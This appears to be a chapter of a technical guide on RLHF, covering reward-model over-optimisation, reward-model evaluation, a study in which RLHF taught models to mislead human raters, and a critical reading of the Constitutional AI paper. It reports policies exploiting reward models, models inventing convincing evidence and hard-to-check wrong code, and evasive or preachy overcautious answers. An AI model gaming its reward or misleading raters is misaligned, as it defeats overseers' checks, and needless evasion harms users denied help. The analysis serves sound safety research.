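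Bai and colleagues also tried a test that needed no new human comparisons. They split their existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only for scoring. If a policy exploits a quirk in one half of the data, its score should rise under the reward model it was trained against but not under the other.

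The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. The team repeated the test with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were more robust.

The figure of 150,000 is specific to this test, in which each reward model had only half of the data and the policies could write at most 32 tokens per response, compared with 128 in the team's other runs. Other developers would have to find the point of divergence for their own set-ups.

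The developer also doesn't have to stop training as soon as the training and held-out scores diverge. If both are still rising, the training score exaggerates the improvement, but the policy may still be getting better. A fall in the held-out score is a stronger reason to stop.

The test can't detect errors that both reward models share. For example, both could learn the crowdworkers' preference for dead web links and would then agree about a policy that produced them. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, though divergence is still good evidence of one.

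### How over-optimisation develops

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the first detailed over-optimisation curves for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 of which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

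The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence that the RLHF penalty uses. For best-of-n sampling, another name for rejection sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

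$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. In best-of-n sampling, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 16 responses gives 1.8 and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

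We can use these formulas to calculate how much gold-score gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. The table gives the gain as a share of its maximum.

| Distance relative to the peak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | 75% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 75% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 89% | 61% |

The curves are flat near the top, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact peak, and usually couldn't. Suppose a policy's Elo gain from reinforcement learning follows the same curve and peaks at 200 points. Going 20% past the peak lowers the score by about 4 points, which would take tens of thousands of comparisons to detect. Going 50% past it lowers the score by about 22 points, which takes about 2,000 comparisons to detect. When people can't tell two snapshots apart, the earlier one is safer because it has had less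 opportunity to exploit the reward model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial model. It made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In Anthropic's runs, the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1.

When a policy learns from imperfect scores, they inevitably exaggerate its improvement, because choosing the highest-scoring responses favours those that the reward model happens to overrate. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then true quality rises half as much as the score. Since it still rises, noise of this kind doesn't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Explaining the fall requires either a different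 pattern of noise or systematic errors, such as a kind of response that the reward model always overrates.

Better reward models delay the decline. Proxy reward models with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance as those of smaller policies.

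Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, found it in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length didn't help and may have made the problem worse.

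### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; D_{\text{KL}}\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A small dataset limits the gain however hard the developer optimises, and a small KL budget limits it however much data there is. The best budget grows with $\ln M$. For best-of-n sampling, this means that doubling the comparisons roughly doubles the number of candidates a developer can usefully choose from.

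One experiment on the effect of data used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general conclusion that returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by only 12%.

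The pattern persisted when the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. However, they did not train any policies with reinforcement learning or have people judge the results.

The theory also assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing which are good. A developer can do better by comparing responses from the improved policy.

### Refreshing the comparisons

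Bai and colleagues had too few excellent responses in their training data, so each week they collected new comparisons of responses from their best policies so far. They added these to the old comparisons before retraining. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several snapshots at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained only on older data. However, the newer policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, both trained only for helpfulness and with identical settings:

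| | Original data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| From the initial model | About 44,000 | About 15,000 |
| From rejection sampling | None | About 15,000 |
| From weekly updated policies | None | About 15,000 |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on mixed data. This is good evidence that comparisons between better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons between poor ones.

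The result is weaker evidence for weekly updates in particular, because a third of the mixed data came from rejection sampling, which doesn't require retraining the policy. Another group with data from only the initial model and rejection sampling would have separated the effect of rejection sampling from that of weekly updates. The team also thought the quality of its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, so the newer comparisons may have had better labels.

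A developer can tell when it needs new comparisons by checking where the policy's scores fall among those of the responses in the comparison data. In an earlier Anthropic run, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of that range, but its helpfulness scores were well inside it. The team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness and probably hadn't optimised enough for helpfulness. More training on the same mix of prompts would have pushed the policy further into a range where the reward model had few training examples.

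### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured what share of the achievable gain a policy got from training on the proxy. If training on the gold scores would raise quality by 2 points and training on the proxy raised it by 1.5, the policy got 75% of the gain.

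More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

If a reward model's errors were only random noise, its accuracy would determine how much of a rise in its score was real. Under the same assumptions as before, the share is 35% at an accuracy of 70%, 50% at 75%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. Accuracy here is measured against true quality, not noisy human labels. In the experiments, some proxies did not fit this pattern. With one gold model, the true score hardly fell as optimisation continued, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but a policy can exploit even a rare error if it can produce the kind of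 response that triggers it every time.

For PPO, accuracy predicted policy quality best on test comparisons between a response ranked near the top and one ranked in the middle, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses. Calibration error barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO. Calibration is still needed to convert scores into win rates, but it seems a poor way to choose between reward models.

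The spread of a reward model's scores may also matter. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that how well a reward model works in RLHF depends partly on how much its scores vary across one policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's four responses correctly but scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The policy gets almost no signal about which to generate more often. A reward model that scored them −1, 0, 2 and 1 would get one pair wrong but train the policy much faster. Because the spread depends on which responses the policy generates, a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

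Malik and colleagues found a related difference when they tested how well their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted practical results. It predicted the results of best-of-n sampling very well. They had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses to each prompt in tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests.

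For PPO, the benchmark mostly helped rule out bad reward models. The team used 17 reward models to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on similar data with direct preference optimisation scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same score, as long as they suited the policy.

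Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they started from a different model than the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ only in their post-training, yet reward models built on the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model. This advice is sensible, although the evidence comes from one policy and from task scores, not human preferences.

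Another approach is to change the benchmark. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites work in which pessimistic evaluations predicted policy performance better than averages did. That makes sense if training steers policies toward a reward model's weak points.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. It uses pairs of responses that are similar in general quality, but only one response in each pair meets that user's criteria. The researchers report that their benchmark predicts policy quality much better than earlier personalised benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for the others.

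These correlations come from only six reward models, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues point out that each model's accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, but that doesn't make up for having so few models to rank. The AI judge that assessed the policies used the same criteria that defined the new benchmark's correct answers, which should favour that benchmark over the others.

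Accuracy is good enough for drawing up a shortlist of reward models. To choose between the best candidates, a developer should train a policy briefly with each one and have people compare the results. The shortlist should include a reward model built from the policy's own starting model, even if others score higher on public benchmarks.

### When the raters are misled

Human comparisons can reveal that a policy has exploited its reward model, but only if people notice what is wrong with the responses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF can teach a model to fool people as well as the reward model.

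The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and did not instruct them to deceive. For the question task, they tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly written a few simple tests.

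People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged answers to the questions were experienced in this kind of reading task and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
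|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. A developer who relied on approval would have kept the later snapshot each time and believed it was more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

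Through RLHF, the models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that the raters wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' higher error rate, since those judging answers to questions used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after it. The increase was also widespread, affecting 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up.

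In a further check, models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem and that RLHF doesn't inevitably produce it.

The study doesn't show how often this happens with other models or with more careful raters. Raters had three minutes, which is far too little to read a 5,000-token passage closely, and a reward based on two simple tests strongly encourages programs that pass only simple tests. Raters also judged one output at a time. In a pairwise comparison, they might notice the mistake by seeing a correct answer beside the wrong one. Still, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena data, a standard source of preferences, and many rating tasks are equally rushed.

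The usual safeguards might not detect this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when human approval is both the training signal and the final test, the failures of the two will be correlated. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but here it did little better than chance. To find such errors, they needed answers they could check without relying on the raters.

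### Warning signs

Some of the signs below can have harmless causes, so the developer should make the check before abandoning a run.

| Warning sign | Check | What to do if the check confirms a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises, but a reward model trained on separate comparisons levels off or gives lower scores | Have people compare the current snapshot with one from before the split | Keep the earlier snapshot |
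| The policy's scores are higher than almost all of those in the comparison data | Collect comparisons of its current responses, and measure the reward model's accuracy and calibration on them | Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons |
| The predicted Elo gain is larger than the measured one | Score the conversations from the human test with the reward model | If the gap closes, make the training prompts more like real conversations; otherwise collect new comparisons |
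| Responses get longer or repeat stock phrases, as in over-trained constitutional models | Read random samples from successive snapshots, and have people compare responses of similar length | Go back to an earlier snapshot and add comparisons that penalise the habit |
| An accurate reward model barely improves the policy | Look at how much its scores vary between responses to the same prompt | Train a reward model from the policy's own starting model, using similar prompts |
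| Human approval rises, but results on tasks with known answers don't | Measure how often raters approve wrong answers, and give experts unlimited time to check a sample | Use verified answers for training and testing where possible, and give raters more time and better tools |

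## Reading the 2022 Constitutional AI paper

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained on AI judgements of harm to assistants trained on human ones. Most of the support for this comes from Elo scores, which compare four kinds of model:

- The helpful-only model learned by RLHF from human comparisons of helpfulness alone.
- The human-feedback baseline learned by RLHF from human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness.
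- The revision model is a pretrained model that the team fine-tuned on answers rewritten to follow the constitution.
- The constitutional model is the revision model after reinforcement learning, with harmlessness labels from an AI and helpfulness labels from people. In one version, the AI labeller reasoned step by step before choosing.

### Who judged what

The paper's main charts rely on four different judges. Only the first row below describes people comparing finished assistants.

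| Judge | What it judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers choosing between two responses | Live conversations with 24 snapshots | The constitutional model is the most harmless, at no great cost to helpfulness |
| Reward models trained on human labels | Successive rewrites of answers to harmful prompts | Harmlessness scores rise with each rewrite and helpfulness scores fall |
| Anthropic's researchers, who wrote and ranked the responses | 438 pairs of responses | Large language models that reason step by step come close to a reward model trained on human labels |
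| A model fitted to crowdworkers' harm ratings | 256 responses to each of 64 harmful prompts | The helpful-only model gets more harmful during training, while the baseline and the constitutional model get less harmful |

The reward models scored answers before and after each of four rewrites. No policy had been trained to raise these harmlessness scores, so over-optimisation is not a concern. Calibration is still a concern because Anthropic's reward models were less reliable at high scores, so Bai and colleagues advise caution about the later gains. After reading samples, they thought the first rewrite removed most of the harm.

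In one sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model recommends small items such as candy. In its first rewrite, the model advises against theft and suggests food banks. It keeps that advice in the next three rewrites and mostly adjusts the wording. In the last rewrite, it stops mentioning that theft is illegal, because it had criticized this as too intense for young children.

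The number of principles in the constitution did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores. According to a chart caption, more principles made the rewrites more varied, but the main text says the team did not study this quantitatively. Writing a critique before each rewrite helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones, whose critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, which is a weak reason if they are often wrong.

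Bai and colleagues used the 438 pairs to test whether a language model could do the labelling. Researchers had written 221 of them for Anthropic's 2021 paper, and the best models chose correctly on well over 90% of those. The other 217 were new, harder and mostly about subtle harms. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models significantly, and averaging over five attempts helped a little more. Bai and colleagues expected from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

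That reward model was probably at a disadvantage because an evasive response is labelled as worse in some of the new pairs, and the crowdworkers whose choices trained it had probably favoured evasion. The test also measures agreement with researchers at the company that wrote the principles, not with users.

In a further test, models classified 254 conversations as harmful or ethical. The team used only conversations that two people had both given the lowest possible harm rating or had both given the highest, so good results show that a model can recognise clear cases.

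### The Elo test

To compare models, Anthropic used the same kind of live conversation as in April, but with crowdworkers from Surge AI instead of mostly from MTurk and Upwork. The workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots that varied in model size and stage of training.

In the charts of scores during training, zero is the score of the revision model, the starting point for the constitutional models. The two RLHF models started from a pretrained model, which was less helpful and less harmless than the revision model. A model's score therefore shows how much its own training added only if it is a constitutional model.

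The 24 snapshots form 276 pairs. If the team spread its comparisons evenly, each pair got about 37 helpfulness comparisons and 29 harmlessness comparisons. These are far too few to compare two snapshots directly, but the joint fit also uses their results against the other 22. If all the comparisons were independent, the gap between two snapshots would have a standard error of about 16 points for helpfulness and 18 for harmlessness, so the 95% margins would be about 32 and 36 points.

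The even spread is an assumption, since the paper gives only the totals. The comparisons are also probably not independent. In the extreme case where each conversation has four comparisons that together carry no more information than one, the standard errors double to about 33 and 37 points. A 100-point gap would still be clear, but a 30-point gap would not. Bai and colleagues write that the version with step-by-step labels "seems" slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the other constitutional model, and that hedge is appropriate for small differences.

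The larger differences are easier to trust. The constitutional model was significantly more harmless than the revision model and both RLHF models. The revision model was less helpful than either RLHF model, and its harmlessness was between theirs. The two RLHF models showed the usual trade-off, with the helpful-only model more helpful and more harmful than the baseline.

### The instruction about evasive answers

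For this test, Anthropic told its workers to choose the more thoughtful and transparent response over the more evasive one if both were similarly harmless. This fits what the company wanted, since Bai and colleagues had written in April that they hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it.

But the human-feedback baseline was trained on labels collected before that instruction existed. The December paper acknowledges that those labels probably rewarded evasiveness. Workers had been choosing the more harmful of two responses, so they rarely marked down a reply like "I can't answer that."

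An outside audit of the public version of those labels supports this. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations that ended in the response crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They classed 11.8% as acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by misunderstanding the question or repeating it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred because the alternative was worse. Good explanations may seldom have been on offer, so the audit doesn't show how often workers chose a non-answer over a good explanation. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices had few good explanations to learn from.

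So the baseline was trained on labels that favoured evasion and then evaluated with a test that penalised it. Suppose workers make 100 comparisons on harmful prompts. Both responses are harmless in 80, only the baseline's is harmful in 10, and only the constitutional model's is harmful in the other 10. The two models are equally harmless, and if workers split the 80 evenly, the Elo gap is zero.

Now suppose that the baseline dodges the question in 40 of those 80, and workers follow the instruction. The constitutional model wins these 40, half of the other 40, and the 10 in which only the baseline did harm. It therefore wins 70 out of 100, which gives it a lead of 147 Elo points in "harmlessness" even though the two models do harm equally often.

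The size of the effect is unknown because the team did not repeat the test without the instruction. The baseline still beat the revision model on harmlessness, so the penalty was not overwhelming.

Evasiveness is also only one of several differences between the baseline and the constitutional model:

| | Human-feedback baseline | Constitutional model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Revision model |
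| Who labelled harmlessness | Crowdworkers | A language model |
| Standard | Each worker's own idea of harm | One of 16 written principles, drawn at random |
| Responses they compared | From Anthropic's earlier assistants | From the revision model |
| Form of the label | One response or the other | A probability |

Every reinforcement learning run used the same settings and the same set of prompts, nearly 1.3 million in all. Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels.

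The difference in responses may matter as much as the difference in labellers. None of the 16 principles given to the AI labeller mentions evasiveness. But the labeller was choosing between two responses from the revision model, which had learned from rewrites that were rarely evasive. Human labels for the same pairs might also have produced a model that engages with requests.

Bai and colleagues disclose most of this. Their chart captions state the instruction, which they believe raised the helpful-only model's harmlessness score and lowered the baseline's. They use this to explain why the two models were much closer in harmlessness than similar models had been in April. In the introduction, they claim only that the constitutional model beat models trained on "previously collected" human labels. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim in their list of contributions that AI labels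 equal or exceed human feedback on harmlessness in general.

The comparison with the helpful-only model is much less affected, because that model never trained on the harmlessness labels. It complied with dangerous requests, and Bai and colleagues give "How do I make anthrax?" as an example. Constitutional training clearly made a helpful model less harmful without human labels for harm, which is an important result even if the comparison with models trained on those labels remains undecided.

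### What the fitted harm score adds

Anthropic also had data in which people rated how harmful a single conversation was, rather than comparing two responses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke a model into bad behaviour and then rate their own success from 0 to 4. For the December paper, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict this rating from the conversation, then used it to score responses from snapshots of each 52-billion-parameter model.

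The result helps to explain the Elo scores. Late in training, harmlessness Elo fell for both the helpful-only model and the baseline. By the fitted score, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, as one would expect, but the baseline became less harmful. Growing evasiveness, which the team suspected was the cause, therefore explains the baseline's falling Elo better than growing harm does.

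An evasive model does well on the fitted score because a worker who gets only "I won't respond" has failed to make the model say anything bad. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, the hardest models to provoke used rejection sampling, and the researchers thought these models were harmless mostly because they evaded. The fitted score is therefore closer than the harmlessness Elo to a measure of harm alone.

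The score is also a rough measure. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and the original worker was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.32). Reducing the scale to successful or unsuccessful raised kappa to 0.49. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 workers, so the fitted model mostly learned their standards. Bai and colleagues warn that the scores may not be well calibrated because workers used the scale differently.

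Averaging 256 responses per prompt removes most of the random variation in a model's responses, but the team used only 64 hand-picked prompts. The direction of each model's change is therefore more reliable than any small difference between the baseline and the constitutional model.

### A more direct comparison of labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, point out that the December paper did not directly compare human with AI feedback. They ran that comparison at Google. Using response pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, they trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on choices made by the language model PaLM 2. They then used each reward model to train a policy from the same starting model.

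To measure harmlessness, evaluators marked each response separately as harmless or harmful. They marked 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels, and 64% for the starting model. On helpfulness, the policy trained on AI labels had a 52% win rate against the one trained on human labels, which was not distinguishable from 50%.

This removes most of the differences in the table above, and no rule about evasiveness influenced the ratings. But Anthropic had collected the human labels by asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response without defining harm. The study shows that AI labels beat those human labels. Crowdworkers with clearer instructions might have matched the AI.

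The AI labeller matched the human choices on at most 72% of harmlessness comparisons, and the rate varied with the prompt. The policy trained on its labels still turned out safer than the one trained on human labels, so its disagreements with humans were probably not all mistakes.

Lee and colleagues marked responses separately because many pairs were equally safe and evaluators found them hard to rank. The same was probably true in Anthropic's test. If so, the instruction about evasive answers determined the outcome of a large share of the harmlessness comparisons.

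### How the AI labelled comparisons

The AI labeller answered a multiple-choice question about each pair of responses, after seeing a few worked examples of the task. The researchers took the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that it gave to options A and B and used

$$t = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

as the label. A reward model that fits a label of $t$ exactly would score A above B by

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

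| Label for A | Gap in reward-model score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |
| 100% | No finite gap | No finite lead |

These soft labels produced much better results than hard ones, which record only the winner. Bai and colleagues suspect calibration is the reason. Training on hard labels pushes the two responses' scores apart without limit, whether the choice was obvious or nearly a tie.

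*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* checks the labeller's calibration by comparing its probabilities with how often it was right on the researchers' test questions. The 52-billion-parameter labeller was reasonably well calibrated, which is encouraging but imprecise. Sorting all 438 questions into ten equal groups would put about 44 in each, so an observed rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

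The test questions also differ from the training data. Researchers wrote each question to have a better and a worse response, while each training pair was two attempts by the same model, and in many pairs the two were probably almost equally harmless. A labeller could therefore be calibrated on the test questions but over-confident on the training pairs. A developer copying the method should have people judge a few hundred of the training pairs.

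### Clamping after step-by-step reasoning

When the labeller reasoned first, it usually ended by naming one option as better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 even when neither option was clearly better. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

The researchers dealt with this by clamping the probabilities, which moves any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for the main results. A label of 99% then becomes 60%, and the corresponding score gap shrinks from 4.60 to 0.41. A policy can therefore gain much less reward from an exaggerated response.

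Clamping leaves the labels miscalibrated. If the labeller is right 90% of the time when it assigns 99%, a label of 60% understates its accuracy instead of overstating it. Nearly every label also becomes either 40% or 60%, so the reward model learns which response was preferred but not how strongly. The paper describes the improvements as qualitative and gives no measurements for the different ranges, so other developers should not adopt the 40–60% range without testing it.

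*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why the problem arises. Under this theory, a language model's confidence in an answer should be calibrated if the model can predict, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration because the answer then depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the effect in AI judges. They rescaled each judge's options to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of its probability distribution over them. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, so reasoning removed almost all of the expressed doubt.

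Reasoning also reduced accuracy in most tests where judges gave scores. It usually helped when judges chose between two responses, as Anthropic's labeller did. With probabilities averaged over both orders of the responses, Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.2% of the time with reasoning and 68.6% without. GPT-4o was an exception on the same benchmark, at 88.6% with reasoning and 90.5% without. Anthropic's decision to keep the reasoning and correct the confidence was therefore sensible for the models of 2022, but a developer with a stronger labeller should test whether reasoning helps.

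Another way to capture the model's uncertainty is to sample its reasoning several times and average the resulting probabilities. If four attempts give option A 98% and a fifth gives it 2%, the average is 79%. Bai and colleagues did this with five attempts on their test questions, but labelling 182,831 training pairs that way would have taken five times as much computation. The extra computation may not be worthwhile, since Lee and colleagues found that averaging made their labeller agree less with people.

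### Stock phrases

Bai and colleagues found that over-trained constitutional models answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model's response is a firm rejection of the idea, followed by "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

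A milder version of the habit appears in the samples that the paper includes to show the method working. The version with step-by-step labels answers six sensitive questions, and three of its answers include the words "I'm here to support you". The phrase suits a child reporting abuse, but the model also says it to someone who asks whether Asians can be trusted, and suggests therapy. Anthropic had found in April that its human-feedback models recommended therapy too readily.

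The researchers tried to reduce this behaviour by rewriting some principles. One rewritten principle told the labeller to avoid responses that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also credit the mix of 16 principles with making the reward model more robust, and the soft or clamped labels with improving responses. They judged all of this by reading samples. They could have tested it by counting common phrases in each snapshot's responses, which would have taken almost no effort.

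Repetition was worse in a small replication. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B, with GPT-4o as the labeller and direct preference optimisation in place of reinforcement learning. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the model sometimes ended its answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers used for fine-tuning.

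The model's average score on MT-bench, a test of conversation, fell by 9.8%. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score dropped from 6.84 to 6.63. Zhang concludes that only larger models can improve themselves in this way. An experiment with one small model can't establish that, especially since the fault came from training data that Zhang could have cleaned.

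### Objections to "harmless but non-evasive"

Bai and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as "a harmless but non-evasive AI assistant". One commenter on *Paper: Constitutional AI*, an Alignment Forum post about the work, called this deceptive. Elo scores can show that one model is less harmful than another, but not that either meets a standard for harmlessness. The commenter admired the research and suggested "more harmless and less evasive" instead. Another commenter agreed that the wording could have been more precise, but sympathised with the need to keep an abstract short.

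The objection is correct about Elo scores, and the difference between relative and absolute results can matter in practice. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that basic training on AI feedback raised a model's win ratio in human comparisons, while the share of responses people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The researchers attribute the fall to AI labels that were unreliable on certain kinds of task, which left the reward model unable to judge whether answers were correct.

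The December paper doesn't rely only on Elo scores. It also reports a fitted harm score, which rates each conversation on its own, and prints samples that readers can judge for themselves. The baseline flatly refuses three of the six sensitive questions, including one about why so many Black and Brown people are in prison, while the constitutional model answers all six. In the introduction, the researchers accurately call the assistant "relatively harmless". The abstract overstates the result, but readers can see its limits in the rest of the paper.

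Scott Alexander (2023) raises a different criticism in *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*. He repeats Anthropic's finding that constitutional models are less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, but adds in a footnote that they are also less helpful at a given level of harmlessness. Both can be true only where the two scores rise together, as they may while training improves a model in both respects. Where improving one score lowers the other, a model that is less harmful at equal helpfulness is also more helpful at equal harmlessness. Alexander thinks the chart shows that the gain in harmlessness is larger than the loss in helpfulness.

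A more serious worry is that a model that always engages has more chances to say something harmful. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested self-critique in small models after removing much of their tendency to refuse. Llama-3.1 often recognised that its answer was harmful, but then added warnings and left the harmful content in place. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 mostly failed to notice the harm. These models are much smaller than Anthropic's and did not go through the reinforcement learning stage, so such failures may be rarer in the full method. But a rater could miss harmful content that comes with warnings, because the answer looks thoughtful and isn't evasive.

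Bai and colleagues should also have given a rate for their claim that the constitutional model is "virtually never evasive". They could have drawn 300 responses to harmful prompts at random and had people mark whether each one engaged with the question and whether it contained anything harmful. If none of the 300 were evasive, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. The harmfulness marks would show how often the model was harmful when it did engage.

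## Reading the two later constitutional papers

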